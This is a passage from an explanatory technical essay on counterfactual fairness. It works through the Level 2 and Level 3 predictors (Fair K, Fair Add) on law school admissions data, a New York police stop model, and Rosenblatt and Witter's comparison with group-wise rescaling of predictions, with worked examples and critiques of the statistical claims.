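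Rosenblatt and Witter go further and write that latent variables contain information on features within a person's control, which are fair to base decisions on. They also refer to the "inherent 'worthiness'" of latent variables. This does not follow from the mathematics, because independence from A means only that K has the same distribution in every group. A childhood illness could be equally common in all groups and lower scores in every group, but children don't control whether they get it.

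Giving K a neutral name would prevent some misunderstandings, but the fairness argument would still need the claim that race does not affect K, which is hard to defend without some idea of what K is. Rosenblatt and Witter used a rank-based test to compare the inferred K across four groups of students, defined by race and sex, and found no detectable difference (H = 0.347, p = 0.951). This is reassuring about the fit, but it is weak evidence that K is free of racial influence, because the race and sex terms in the model exist to absorb such differences. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) still used the Level 2 method to infer a latent variable in its law school experiment, and notes that bias may persist if that variable remains entangled with the protected attribute.

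The name of the latent variable matters most in another example from the supplement to the 2017 paper. It uses 38,609 records of men whom the New York police stopped in 2014. In the model, arrests, frisks, searches, the use of force and the discovery of weapons depend on race and a single latent variable, "Criminality". Kusner and colleagues say that this variable stands for other aspects of a person, independent of race, that the police have used. They do not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model. Under the model, any prediction based on Criminality is counterfactually fair with respect to race. But four of the five observed features record what the officers did, so "police suspicion" would describe the variable at least as well.

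## Level 3: what is gained by predicting from residuals?

A Level 2 model leaves part of every score to chance. At Level 3, a student's race, sex and error terms together determine the scores exactly. Kusner and colleagues suggest an additive error model, in which each feature V is a function of its direct causes plus an error term e:

V = f(direct causes of V) + e

They cite *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013), which uses such models to work out the direction of cause and effect from data. The function f can have any shape, as in the definition in *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data Settings* (2026). But the error must be added to f, so the size of its contribution can't depend on the causes.

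When errors are additive, abduction only requires subtraction, since e = V − f(direct causes of V). If A is the only direct cause of the score, the residual contains everything about the score that A does not explain, including knowledge, tutoring and luck on the day. A does not affect the errors, so by Lemma 1 any predictor that uses only errors is counterfactually fair, provided the model is right.

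The error can be highly predictive, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out, even though many papers call it "noise". In the earlier example with two scores, A accounts for only 3% of the variance in each score if the two groups are equally large, and the residual accounts for the other 97%.

### How Fair Add works

Fair Add is the Level 3 predictor for the law school data. Its model has three equations, where R is race and S is sex:

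GPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + e₁

LSAT = b₂ + r₂R + s₂S + e₂

FYA = b₃ + r₃R + s₃S + e₃

Building the predictor takes three steps:

1. Fit one regression of GPA on race and sex, and another of LSAT on race and sex.
2. Subtract each student's fitted values from their actual GPA and LSAT to get two residuals.
3. Train a model to predict first-year average from the two residuals.

For a new applicant, the school reuses the fitted regressions to compute the residuals. It doesn't need to run MCMC or choose a distribution for the errors.

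The prediction does not use the third equation directly, because an applicant's e₃ is unknown, but the equation shows where Fair Add gets its predictive power. Neither GPA nor LSAT appears in the equation for FYA, so if the three errors were independent of one another, the residuals would not help predict FYA and Fair Add could only predict the average for everyone. Kusner and colleagues assume that the errors are independent of race and sex but allow them to be correlated with one another, as they would be if they shared a cause such as knowledge.

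This departs from the model of Peters and colleagues, who assume that no hidden variable affects two observed variables and therefore require all the errors to be jointly independent. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, treat correlated errors as a sign of such a hidden variable.

Fair Add also assumes that the effects of race and sex add up. If race lowered women's LSAT scores more than men's, the residuals would not average zero for every combination of race and sex. A modeller could fix this by estimating a separate average for each combination.

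### Two residuals instead of one estimate

The applicant with A = 1 has scores of 0.5 and 1.0, and A lowers each score by 0.5. Subtracting this effect of −0.5 from each score gives residuals of 1.0 and 1.5. If A had been 0, the scores would have been 1.0 and 1.5, and the residuals would have been the same. The predictor uses both residuals.

Level 2 compresses the same two scores into one estimate of knowledge, 0.83, which stays the same if the scores are swapped.

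Suppose the second test also rewards careful reading, which helps in law school, so the outcome is

Y = K + 0.5 × (the noise in score 2)

A regression of Y on the two residuals gives them weights of 0.17 and 0.67. The following table compares this regression with one on the Level 2 estimate.

| Predictor | Scores 0.5 and 1.0 | Scores 1.0 and 0.5 | Share of the variance in Y explained |
|---|---|---|---|
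| Level 2, from the estimate of K | 1.04 | 1.04 | 83% |
| Level 3, from both residuals | 1.17 | 0.92 | 93% |

Kusner and colleagues say that Level 3 "maximizes the information extracted" by the fair predictor. Subtraction removes the effect of A from the scores and keeps everything else, so anyone who knows A and the residuals can reconstruct the scores exactly. An estimate of K doesn't allow this reconstruction.

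The extra information is not always useful. If the noise in both scores were pure luck and Y depended only on K, the regression would give each residual a weight of 1/3 and predict 0.83 for the applicant, as Level 2 does. So the advantage of Level 3 depends on how much the single latent variable leaves out. In the law school data, that variable seems to have left something out, because Fair Add was more accurate than Fair K.

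### What if one score affects another?

Fair Add's equations don't include an effect of GPA on LSAT. Kilbertus and colleagues include one in their version of the law school model, so they compute the LSAT residual by regressing LSAT on both the protected attribute and GPA.

The two-score example can include such an arrow. Suppose that

Score 1 = −0.5A + e₁

Score 2 = −0.2A + 0.6 × Score 1 + e₂

A still lowers score 2 by 0.5 in total, 0.2 directly and 0.3 through score 1. The applicant's errors are now e₁ = 1.0 and e₂ = 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Changing A to 0 raises score 1 to 1.0 and score 2 to 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.5, the same counterfactual scores as before.

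If the predictor is linear, the predictions do not change either. The residual from the simpler model, 1.5, equals 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.9, so it is a weighted sum of the two new errors. A linear regression can therefore produce the same predictions from either pair. Fair Add is thus less sensitive to the details of the graph than it might appear, at least when all the relationships are linear.

### Subtracting averages is not always enough

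A regression on group membership makes the average residual zero in every group. But Level 3 requires the errors to be independent of A, so their whole distribution must be the same in every group.

Suppose that scores vary twice as much in the advantaged group:

X = −0.5A + (2 − A)U

U has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is independent of A. The average score is 0 when A = 0 and −0.5 when A = 1, so subtracting each group's average leaves residuals of 2U and U. The next table shows what happens to two applicants with A = 1.

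| Applicant | Actual score | Actual residual | Counterfactual score | Counterfactual residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the group average | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Below the group average | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

A predictor that uses these residuals is not counterfactually fair. Relative to the counterfactual case, it underrates the stronger applicant and overrates the weaker one. These errors cancel on average, but not when a school admits only people with residuals above 2. If scores are normally distributed, the school would admit 16% of the advantaged group and 2% of the other.

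Dividing each residual by its group's standard deviation solves the problem here because it recovers U. This case is an example of a location-scale model, in which a cause can change the spread of its effect as well as the average. Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2022) study these models in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) state the general conditions in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*. Subtracting group averages guarantees counterfactual fairness if a change in the unobserved cause has the same effect on the feature in every group. If the effect has the same sign in every group but differs in size, the modeller can instead use quantile mapping, which finds a person's relative position in their own group and looks up the value at that position in each of the other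 groups.

They tested this on simulated loan applications with log-normally distributed incomes, increasing the spread of log income in the advantaged group from 1 to 2.8 times that in the other group. An earlier algorithm that subtracts group averages did not achieve counterfactual fairness, while quantile mapping reduced measured unfairness to zero. The unfairness measure also used quantile mapping to construct the counterfactuals. This was legitimate in the simulation because the researchers had written an income equation that met the weaker condition, but a zero on real data would be less convincing.

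Whether a residual stays the same in the counterfactual also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose membership of a group halves a person's income, and the group averages are $25,000 and $50,000. Someone in the poorer group who earns $20,000 is $5,000 below that group's average. In the counterfactual they would earn $40,000, which is $10,000 below the richer group's average. The residual changes, but it would have stayed the same if the modeller had used the logarithm of income, because halving income subtracts a constant from its logarithm.

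The law school models have a similar problem. The Level 2 model gives LSAT a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so two groups with expected scores of 36 and 25 at the same level of knowledge would have standard deviations of 6 and 5. If that model were right and race affected LSAT, Fair Add's LSAT residuals could not be independent of race. The two models therefore cannot both be exactly true, though both can be useful approximations.

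Test scores with a maximum are harder to handle. Chen and colleagues describe a female student who scores 0.98 out of 1 on a test where men average 0.5 more than women. The additive model gives her a counterfactual score of 1.48, which is impossible. In a simulation with capped scores, none of the methods they compared was counterfactually fair. Students of different ability can all get a perfect score, so a residual can't distinguish between them.

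### Can the data show that the errors are independent?

Ordinary least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with race and sex in the training data by construction, so zero correlation there is not evidence that the model is right. In *Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias*, Chen and Zhu (2024) prove that zero correlation is enough for counterfactual fairness if the features and the protected attributes are jointly normal, because uncorrelated variables are then independent. But a yes-or-no attribute cannot be normally distributed, so the theorem does not cover the usual coding of race and sex. Chen and Zhu report that their method still worked well in experiments with categorical attributes.

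A better check compares the whole distribution of residuals across groups. Peters and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm that runs a regression and then tests whether the residuals are independent of the inputs. According to the supplement to the 2017 paper, the data can falsify the independence assumption. Rosenblatt and Witter later tested the law school residuals and found that they depended on group.

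### The same error in both worlds

Even a perfect result on such a test would not verify Fair Add's assumption that a student's error would have been exactly the same if their race or sex had been different.

Silva explains what this involves using the equation X = A + e, in which all the scores a person could have had share one error term. In an alternative model, X = A + e_A, a person has a separate error for each value of A. If those errors all have the same distribution, no experiment can distinguish the two models, because nobody's score is ever observed under two values of A.

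The applicant's first score has a residual of 1.0. Suppose errors are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's error under A = 1 and their error under A = 0. The average counterfactual error for people with this residual is then ρ × 1.0. Fair Add assumes that ρ = 1, so the error stays at 1.0. If ρ were 0.5, the counterfactual error would average 0.5 and vary from person to person. If ρ were −1, the counterfactual error would be −1.0, as in the earlier example where a second model fitted the data equally well but reversed the effect of U.

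Setting ρ = 1 seems a reasonable convention for luck on the day, since we can imagine the same student having the same headache during the exam. It is harder to defend for private tutoring, which is also in the residual. If race affects which students get tutoring, a student who had a tutor might not have had one in the counterfactual case. Subtracting the group average removes the average effect of this on scores but does not show which students would have gained or lost a tutor.

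Level 2 makes the same assumption about K but not about the rest of the score. Generali Lince and colleagues, who draw fresh noise for each counterfactual record, describe their own model as Level 2 for this reason. At Level 3, setting A to the value it already has always returns the person's real record, but they acknowledge as a drawback that their model generally does not do this.

### Is Level 3 a compromise?

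Rosenblatt and Witter describe Level 3 as a compromise between the simplicity of Level 1 and the complexity of Level 2. In their account, a deterministic function of the protected attributes explains each feature, and the difference between the function's value and the actual feature is a "special explanation term", another name for the residual. The word "explanation" is a little misleading, because this is the part of the feature that the protected attributes leave unexplained. The residual does not explain why a student did well, and it may contain both merit and luck.

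Silva replies that Level 3 was "most definitely not meant to be" a compromise. The 2017 paper supports him, as it lists the levels in order of "increasing strength" of assumption and puts Level 3 last. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) also describes a Level 3 predictor as based on a fully deterministic model. Loftus co-wrote the 2017 paper as well.

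The disagreement is mostly about whether to rank the levels by how easy they are to compute or by how much they assume. Rosenblatt and Witter are right that Level 3 is much easier to compute than Level 2, since it needs only a few regressions and no sampling. But a method that is easy to compute can still require strong assumptions. Fair Add is quick because it assumes that the errors can be found by subtraction and would be the same in the counterfactual case.

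The official ranking is also imperfect. Fair K assumes a single latent variable and a particular distribution for each score, while Fair Add allows the errors to have any distribution. Someone who doubts Fair K's assumptions could reasonably find Fair Add's statistical assumptions weaker, even though its claim about individual counterfactuals is stronger. Kusner and colleagues call Fair Add's assumptions only "slightly stronger".

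### The three levels side by side

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs to the predictor** | Observed features that A does not affect | Latent variables inferred from A and X, plus any Level 1 features | Residuals, plus any Level 1 features |
| **Assumptions** | Which features A affects | Which latent variables exist, that A does not affect them, and how each feature's distribution depends on them | The form of each equation, and errors that are independent of A and the same in the counterfactual case |
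| **Computation** | Drop some features and train an ordinary model | Infer a distribution of latent variables for each person, often with MCMC | Run one regression per feature, subtract, and train an ordinary model |
| **What breaks it** | A hidden effect of A on a feature in use; no usable features left | A latent variable that A affects; the wrong distributions | Different spreads or shapes across groups; capped scores; errors that would change with A |

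## What did the original law school study show?

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict each student's first-year average (FYA), as a school might want to do for its applicants. The team trained each model on 80% of the students and tested it on the other 20%, about 4,360 people.

"Counterfactual Fairness" compared Fair K (Level 2) and Fair Add (Level 3) with two baselines: a Full model, which uses GPA, LSAT, race and sex, and an Unaware model, which uses only GPA and LSAT.

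The study did not include a Level 1 predictor. The team believed that race and sex bias both GPA and LSAT scores, so a Level 1 predictor could only have predicted the same average for everyone.

### How much better than guessing the average?

The error of that constant guess is a baseline for the other models. It equals the standard deviation of FYA, which the 2017 paper does not report, but other evidence puts it between about 0.94 and 0.96. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) gives an RMSE of 0.940 for a constant predictor on the law school data. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) gives 0.952 for a subset of 20,412 white, black and Asian students. In the released data, FYA is a standardised score, and the middle half of students score between −0.55 and 0.75, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.96 if the scores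 follow a bell curve.

The last column below uses this range to estimate how much lower each model's error is than the constant guess's. The replication figures come from *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference*.

| Predictor | RMSE, original study | RMSE, replication | Improvement on guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.873 | 0.873 | 7–9% |
| Unaware | 0.894 | 0.896 | 5–7% |
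| Fair K | 0.929 | 0.936 | 1–3% |
| Fair Add | 0.918 | 0.918 | 2–4% |

The Full model is only slightly better than guessing the average, and the fair predictors lose most of that improvement. Fair Add keeps between a third and a half of it, and Fair K between a sixth and just over a third. Compared with the Full model's error, Fair Add's is 5% higher and Fair K's is 6% higher, which Kusner and colleagues describe as a small loss of accuracy.

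This loss is partly intentional. The Full model uses race and sex to reproduce differences in FYA between groups, and the team believed that FYA was biased too. A fair predictor has to leave those differences out, so it will look worse when tested against the biased outcome.

The original study reports results for a single split of the data, without margins of error. The replication found the same order, but it used the same students, so it cannot show whether the order would hold in other data. The two later papers also tested a Level 2 predictor. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* found that it had a larger error than the Unaware model (0.932 against 0.909), as in the original study, but *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* found a smaller one (0.904 against 0.917). Fair K's rank therefore seems to depend on how researchers select the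 data and fit the model.

The original paper says all four predictors used logistic regression, which is almost certainly a mistake in the text. Logistic regression predicts the probability of belonging to a category, which must be between 0 and 1. But FYA is a continuous score, and the paper's plots show predictions below zero. The team probably used linear regression, as both later papers did for this outcome.

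### Did the predictions change with race and sex?

Kusner and colleagues then tested whether the two baselines, Full and Unaware, were counterfactually fair. Nobody can observe a student's record under a different race, so they simulated the records:

1. They assumed that the Level 2 model was true and fitted its weights to the real data.
2. They used the fitted model to generate one set of records with the students' actual race and sex, and another with one of these attributes changed.
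3. They fitted the baseline predictors to both sets and plotted the distribution of predicted FYA for each.

The study made four comparisons: black and white, Asian and white, Mexican and white, and female and male. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, the two curves in each plot should coincide. In all three racial comparisons, the curves moved apart under both models, though less under the Unaware model than the Full model. For sex, the curves hardly moved under either model.

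Race affects the Unaware model's predictions only through GPA and LSAT. The Full model also takes race as an input, which helps explain why its curves moved further apart.

Changing a student's sex barely changes the Unaware model's inputs, which explains most of the result for sex. In the fitted GPA equation, the weight is 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, so changing a student from male to female raises the expected GPA by only 0.13. In the fitted LSAT equation, both weights are 1.1, so the expected score stays about the same.

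The Full model also uses sex directly, so its predictions could still have changed if sex were strongly related to FYA in some other way. The paper does not give the weight for that link, but a later analysis of the same data suggests that it is weak. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) searched for the subgroups whose average FYA differed most from the overall average. Black men with LSAT scores of 33 or less had the lowest average, 1.03 below the overall figure. The paper divided this gap between race, sex and LSAT using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a total among its contributors. Race accounted for most of the gap, LSAT for a smaller part and sex for almost none. This is a statistical association in one subgroup, not an estimate of a causal effect, but it fits the simulation.

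The baselines therefore passed the test for sex only because sex made little difference in this data set. They could fail on data from a profession where sex strongly affects people's records.

*Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) warns that this kind of population-level test may be inadequate under some conditions. Opposite changes for different students could cancel out, as in the earlier example from Loftus and colleagues. That is unlikely for sex in this experiment, because a linear predictor would move nearly everyone's prediction in the same direction by a similar amount.

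The third step is a more serious problem. Counterfactual fairness compares one fixed model's predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual records. The paper's wording suggests that the team fitted each baseline again on the counterfactual records. If so, the gap between the curves combines the effect of changing race with the effect of changing the model. The paper also gives no number for the size of the gap. Ball later measured much more unfairness in the Unaware model than in the fair ones, and those measurements are more informative.

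### Could the fair predictors have failed?

Kusner and colleagues plotted only the two baselines, so the experiment did not test whether Fair K or Fair Add was fair. Fair K would have passed such a test almost automatically, because the simulation keeps each student's K fixed when it changes race or sex.

Fair Add might not have passed perfectly, because race multiplies the expected LSAT score in the simulated data instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. Suppose the average score is 30 in one group and 36 in another, and a student's knowledge raises the expected score by 10% relative to the group average. The student would be expected to score 33 in the first group and 39.6 in the second. The expected residuals would be 3.0 and 3.6, so Fair Add's prediction would change slightly with race. Plotting Fair Add would have been a simple way to test a fair predictor whose model doesn't match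 the data.

The RMSEs measure accuracy whether or not the causal model is right, because they are calculated from the difference between predicted grades and real students' grades. But the claim that Fair K and Fair Add are fair depends entirely on the model.

Other researchers have questioned the model's structure. *FairPFN* (2025) uses the same data but adds effects of GPA on LSAT and of LSAT on FYA. It adds these effects because students earn their GPA before they take the LSAT, and take the LSAT before their first year of law school. In this model, race and sex affect FYA both directly and through GPA and LSAT. The original study did not compare its results under different causal graphs.

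### What the reviewers asked for

A conference reviewer of the paper by Kusner and colleagues found its definition the most convincing contribution, followed by its algorithm and then its experiments. Because the method needs strong assumptions, the reviewer wanted to see how accuracy and fairness changed when those assumptions failed. The reviewer suggested testing two realistic problems, errors in measuring the variables and causal effects that differ from person to person. For example, the law school model would be wrong if race affected the scores of poor students more than those of rich ones.

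The same reviewer raised selection bias, which occurs when the way people enter a data set distorts the relationships in it. The law school data could easily have this problem, because only admitted students have a first-year average. A student with a low GPA may have got in because of a high LSAT score, which would weaken the relationship between GPA and LSAT scores among admitted students. The Level 2 model uses that relationship to infer knowledge. If schools also considered race in admissions, knowledge could differ by race among students even if it did not among applicants.

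In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues respond to the criticism that their approach would "obviously" do better in a simulation that obeys its assumptions. They call it unwarranted because researchers usually test causal methods on simulated data that fit the method. In their view, an experiment on a new concept should mainly show how competing methods behave with limited data. They agree that testing sensitivity to wrong assumptions is important, but say there are many ways to do it and leave it to later work on approximate versions of counterfactual fairness.

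The researchers are right that simulations of this kind are common, and a first paper on a definition cannot test everything. But their defence does not fit the experiment very well, because they used only one sample size and left the fair predictors out of the fairness test. To learn how the method behaves with limited data, they could have varied the number of students and measured how far the fair predictors departed from perfect fairness. The reviewer's request was also reasonable, because someone might use the method in admissions, where nobody knows the true causal model.

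### The New York police stops

The supplement also uses its Criminality model of 38,609 New York police stops to estimate how race affected past arrests. Police arrested 12.1% of the 4,492 white men stopped and 19.8% of the 2,414 black Hispanic men, the highest rate of any group.

Kusner and colleagues used the model to estimate how many arrests there would have been if every man had been white, and if every man had been black Hispanic:

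| Case | Arrests | Share of all stops |
|---|---|---|
| Actual records | 5,659 | 14.7% |
| Every man white | 3,722 | 9.6% |
| Every man black Hispanic | 6,439 | 16.7% |

Under the model, there would have been 34% fewer arrests in the first case and 14% more in the second. The team also mapped the arrests and marked two areas of the city where the difference was particularly large. They say the result holds only under the model's "(strong) assumptions".

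The totals are also hard to reconcile with the model. The model assumes that Criminality is independent of race, so if every man were white, the arrest rate should be close to the actual rate for white men. There should then be about 4,670 arrests, almost 950 more than reported. If every man were black Hispanic, there should be about 7,640, which is 1,200 more than reported. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps because the groups are so large. The exact totals therefore deserve little weight. The model may have fitted the arrests poorly, or the Criminality it inferred may have differed by race.

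The data also leave out part of any effect of race, because they include only men the police had already stopped. If an officer would not have stopped a man had he been white, the man would not have been arrested either, but the model can change his race only after the stop.

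## Do the three levels beat simpler corrections?

The original study compared Fair K and Fair Add only with the Full and Unaware models. A school could correct its predictions more simply by training an ordinary model and then adjusting the output until every group has the same distribution. In a 2023 paper at the AI conference AAAI, Rosenblatt and Witter tested two such adjustments against the three levels on the law school data. The abstract says that both adjustments outperform all three levels in fairness, accuracy and efficiency, but the published numbers support only part of that claim.

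### Rescaling predictions within each group

The paper calls the two adjustments Listing 1 and Listing 2. Both start from the predictions of a Full model. They require data on each person's group, but not a causal model.

Listing 1 works out how far a prediction is from the average of the person's own group, measured in that group's standard deviations. It then places the person equally far from the average of the whole population:

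ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μₐ)/σₐ

Here ȳ is the original prediction, μₐ and σₐ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions in the person's group, and μ and σ are those of the whole population.

Listing 2 uses percentiles instead. Silva writes it as a formula, which is easier to follow than the original pseudocode, where the two functions are the wrong way round:

ŷ = F⁻¹(Fₐ(ȳ))

Fₐ(ȳ) is the share of the person's group with a prediction of ȳ or lower. F⁻¹ converts that share into the prediction at the same percentile of the whole population.

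Suppose a model predicts first-year averages for ten students, five in each of two groups. The predictions average −0.4 in the group with A = 1 and 0.4 in the group with A = 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. Across all ten students the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Position in own group | Original, A = 1 | Original, A = 0 | Listing 1, either group | Listing 2, either group |
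|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Second | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Third | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | −0.55 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Lowest | −0.85 | −0.05 | −0.75 | −0.55 |

The second-highest student with A = 1 has an original prediction of −0.25, which is 0.15, or half the group's standard deviation, above the group average. Listing 1 predicts the value half a standard deviation above the population average, which is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Listing 2 uses percentiles instead. Four of the five students in the group have an original prediction of −0.25 or lower, so this student is at the 80th percentile. The eighth-lowest of the ten original predictions is 0.40, so Listing 2 predicts 0.40.

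Both methods give the two groups identical predictions here, so both satisfy demographic parity. In general, Listing 1 equalises only the mean and standard deviation, so the full distributions match only if they have the same shape. Rosenblatt and Witter therefore recommend it for normally distributed outcomes and Listing 2 for all others. They warn that Listing 2 reproduces noise as well as signal, including every accidental bump in the population's distribution. In a small group, each percentile depends on a handful of people.

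### Six predictors on the law school data

Rosenblatt and Witter ran the two listings alongside the Full model and their own versions of Levels 1, 2 and 3. All of them used linear regression trained with Adam, which improves a model's weights in small steps. Race and sex each had two values, which gave four groups of students.

The Level 1 row actually represents the unawareness model that Silva objected to. Rosenblatt and Witter used it because they considered features unaffected by the protected attributes to be almost non-existent in practice.

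| Predictor | What it uses | RMSE | H | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Level 1" | GPA and LSAT (unawareness) | 0.933 | 221 | 9.81 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.936 | 0.346 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | Residuals | 0.908 | 69.3 | 5.97 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Listing 1 | Full predictions, rescaled by mean and spread | 0.919 | 0.165 | 0.983 |
| Listing 2 | Full predictions, rescaled by percentile | 0.921 | 0.035 | 0.998 |
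| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.881 | 829 | 2.53 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |

The last two columns come from the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone by prediction, regardless of group, and then compares the average rank in each group. The statistic H is the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups, multiplied by N − 1, where N is the number of people.

In the example of ten students, the original predictions give the two groups average ranks of 3.2 and 7.8. About 64% of the variation in ranks lies between the groups, so H is 9 × 0.64 ≈ 5.8. After either listing, the groups have the same predictions, so H is 0.

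Chance alone makes H larger than zero in most samples. *Mining for gene-environment and gene-gene interactions*, a genetics paper that uses the same formula, notes that H follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. For four groups with identical distributions, H would average about 3 and exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of getting an H at least as large as the observed one if the groups have identical distributions.

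By this test, the predictions of the Full model, unawareness and Level 3 all differ between groups. Level 3's inputs differ too, with H = 10.8 for the GPA residual and 84.6 for the LSAT residual. But H grows with the number of people, so even a modest difference can produce a tiny p-value. If the researchers tested every predictor on the same students, the share of rank variation between groups was about twelve times as large for the Full model as for Level 3, which means Level 3 removed most of the gap.

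### Why a high p-value does not prove parity

Rosenblatt and Witter read the high p-values as evidence that Level 2 and the listings satisfy demographic parity. They describe the test as giving the probability that all the groups come from distributions with the same median, which would mean Level 2 has a 95.1% chance of equal medians.

This is a common mistake. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a p-value is calculated assuming the hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. The 0.951 means that if the four distributions were identical, 95.1% of samples would show a larger difference in ranks than this one. A small difference between the groups could easily produce the same result. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that p-values can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never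 for it, and recommends alternatives such as equivalence tests. In an equivalence test, a school would first decide how large a gap it could tolerate, say 0.05 grade points, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

The test can also miss a difference in spread, because it compares average ranks. In the earlier example, where one group's residuals were twice as spread out as the other's, H would usually be small, even though far more of the first group cleared a fixed cut-off. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that groups can have the same median but different distributions. A school with a fixed cut-off would learn more from the percentage of each group above it than from H.

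Level 2's good result also essentially repeats the result for the inferred knowledge K. The predictions had an H of 0.346, and K had an H of 0.347. The two nearly match because a linear regression on a single variable either keeps everyone's rank or reverses the whole order.

### Do the listings win?

The listings are more accurate than Level 2 and unawareness, but less accurate than Level 3. Level 3's error is 3.1% above the Full model's, compared with 4.3% for Listing 1, 4.5% for Listing 2 and 6.2% for Level 2. The abstract's claim that the listings are more accurate than all three levels is therefore wrong for the law school data, according to the paper's table. The paper gives no margins of error, so I would not treat the 0.002 difference in error between the two listings as meaningful.

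The listings clearly beat Level 3 on parity. Their lead over Level 2 on parity isn't meaningful, because all three values of H are far below what chance would usually produce. The listings still improve on Level 2, because they have a lower error with similar parity. Choosing between the listings and Level 3 involves a trade-off between parity and accuracy. Part of Level 3's accuracy may come from its failure to achieve parity, because keeping some of the difference between groups helps it fit the grades.

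The levels also do not aim for parity. Rosenblatt and Witter did use a relaxed version of counterfactual fairness. Levels 2 and 3 score perfectly on it because their predictions do not change when only the protected attribute changes. Rosenblatt and Witter could not score the listings this way because the listings have no latent variables. Their argument that the listings are counterfactually fair depends on a theorem that Silva rejects.

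The efficiency claim is easy to accept for Level 2, because inferring K is slow and the listings need only one regression and a few summary statistics. Level 3 needs almost as little computation as the listings, so using them instead saves little.

The abstract also says the result holds on several data sets. Rosenblatt and Witter ran the same experiments on two more:

- **Credit default.** They used public data from the lender Home Credit and built the causal model by hand, imitating a domain expert who looks at the data.
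- **Health care.** They generated synthetic data from a causal model of their own, loosely based on research into racial bias in an algorithm for managing patients' care.

The paper includes the causal diagrams for both but leaves the results to an online repository. It is a pity that it omits the health care results, because the researchers wrote the model that generated those data and so knew it was correct. A poor result for Level 2 or Level 3 could not be blamed on a wrong causal model, which is how Silva explains the failure of Level 3 on the law school data.

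### Why did Level 3 fail parity?

If a student's residuals are independent of race and sex, then so is any prediction computed from them. Rosenblatt and Witter nevertheless say that Level 3 "ostensibly satisfies counterfactual fairness" but uses inputs that depend on group. Silva replies that such statements are meaningless if the causal model does not match the process that produced the data.

Silva is right that the result does not count against the definition, but it is still useful. A school would apply Level 3 to real students, and the test shows that at least one of Level 3's assumptions fails for them. The effects of race and sex may not be additive, or the distribution of the residuals may differ in shape between groups.

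There may be a simpler explanation, though, because Level 3 and Listing 1 are closely related. The Full model's prediction for a student in group a has the form

ȳ = cₐ + w₁ × GPA + w₂ × LSAT

where cₐ is a constant for the group. Subtracting the group's average prediction removes cₐ and leaves

w₁ × (GPA − group average) + w₂ × (LSAT − group average)

The brackets contain the student's residuals if the modeller computes them from group averages. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, an ordinary regression of first-year grades on these two residuals gives the same weights, w₁ and w₂. So a linear Level 3 predictor is the Full model's prediction with the differences between group averages removed. Listing 1 also removes these differences, then multiplies the result by σ/σₐ.

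This helps explain the difference in error. The population's spread σ includes the gaps between groups, so it is usually larger than the spread σₐ within one group. In the ten-student example, Listing 1 multiplies each student's distance from the group average by 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.7. The distances from the regression already fit the grades best, so stretching them makes the fit worse.

It makes Level 3's other results harder to understand. A change of spread has little effect on the Kruskal–Wallis test, so a Level 3 predictor of this kind should have an H near Listing 1's 0.165, unless the predictions are strongly skewed. In the benchmark, H is 69.3. Fair Add uses additive effects of race and sex instead of separate group averages, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. The researchers may have computed the residuals with a different function, or training may have stopped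 before reaching the best weights. Silva writes that he does not understand what Level 3 is doing in the benchmark. Until someone repeats the experiment, I would treat both the 0.908 and the 69.3 with caution.

### Can the errors be compared with those from 2017?

Putting the two studies' RMSEs in one table would be misleading, even though both used the same law school survey. The unawareness model, which uses only GPA and LSAT, had an RMSE of 0.894 in Kusner and colleagues' study, but what should be the same model had an RMSE of 0.933 in the 2023 benchmark. The difference of 0.039 is more than three times the gap between Fair K and Fair Add in the original study.

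The errors did not all rise from 2017 to 2023, so a harder set of test students cannot be the whole explanation. The Full model's error rose from 0.873 to 0.881, while the Level 3 predictor's fell from 0.918 to 0.908. Unawareness was more accurate than Level 3 in the first study and less accurate in the second. The studies also coded race and trained their models differently. A comparison between two predictors is meaningful only within one study, where both were tested on the same students.

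### Should a fair predictor keep the order within each group?

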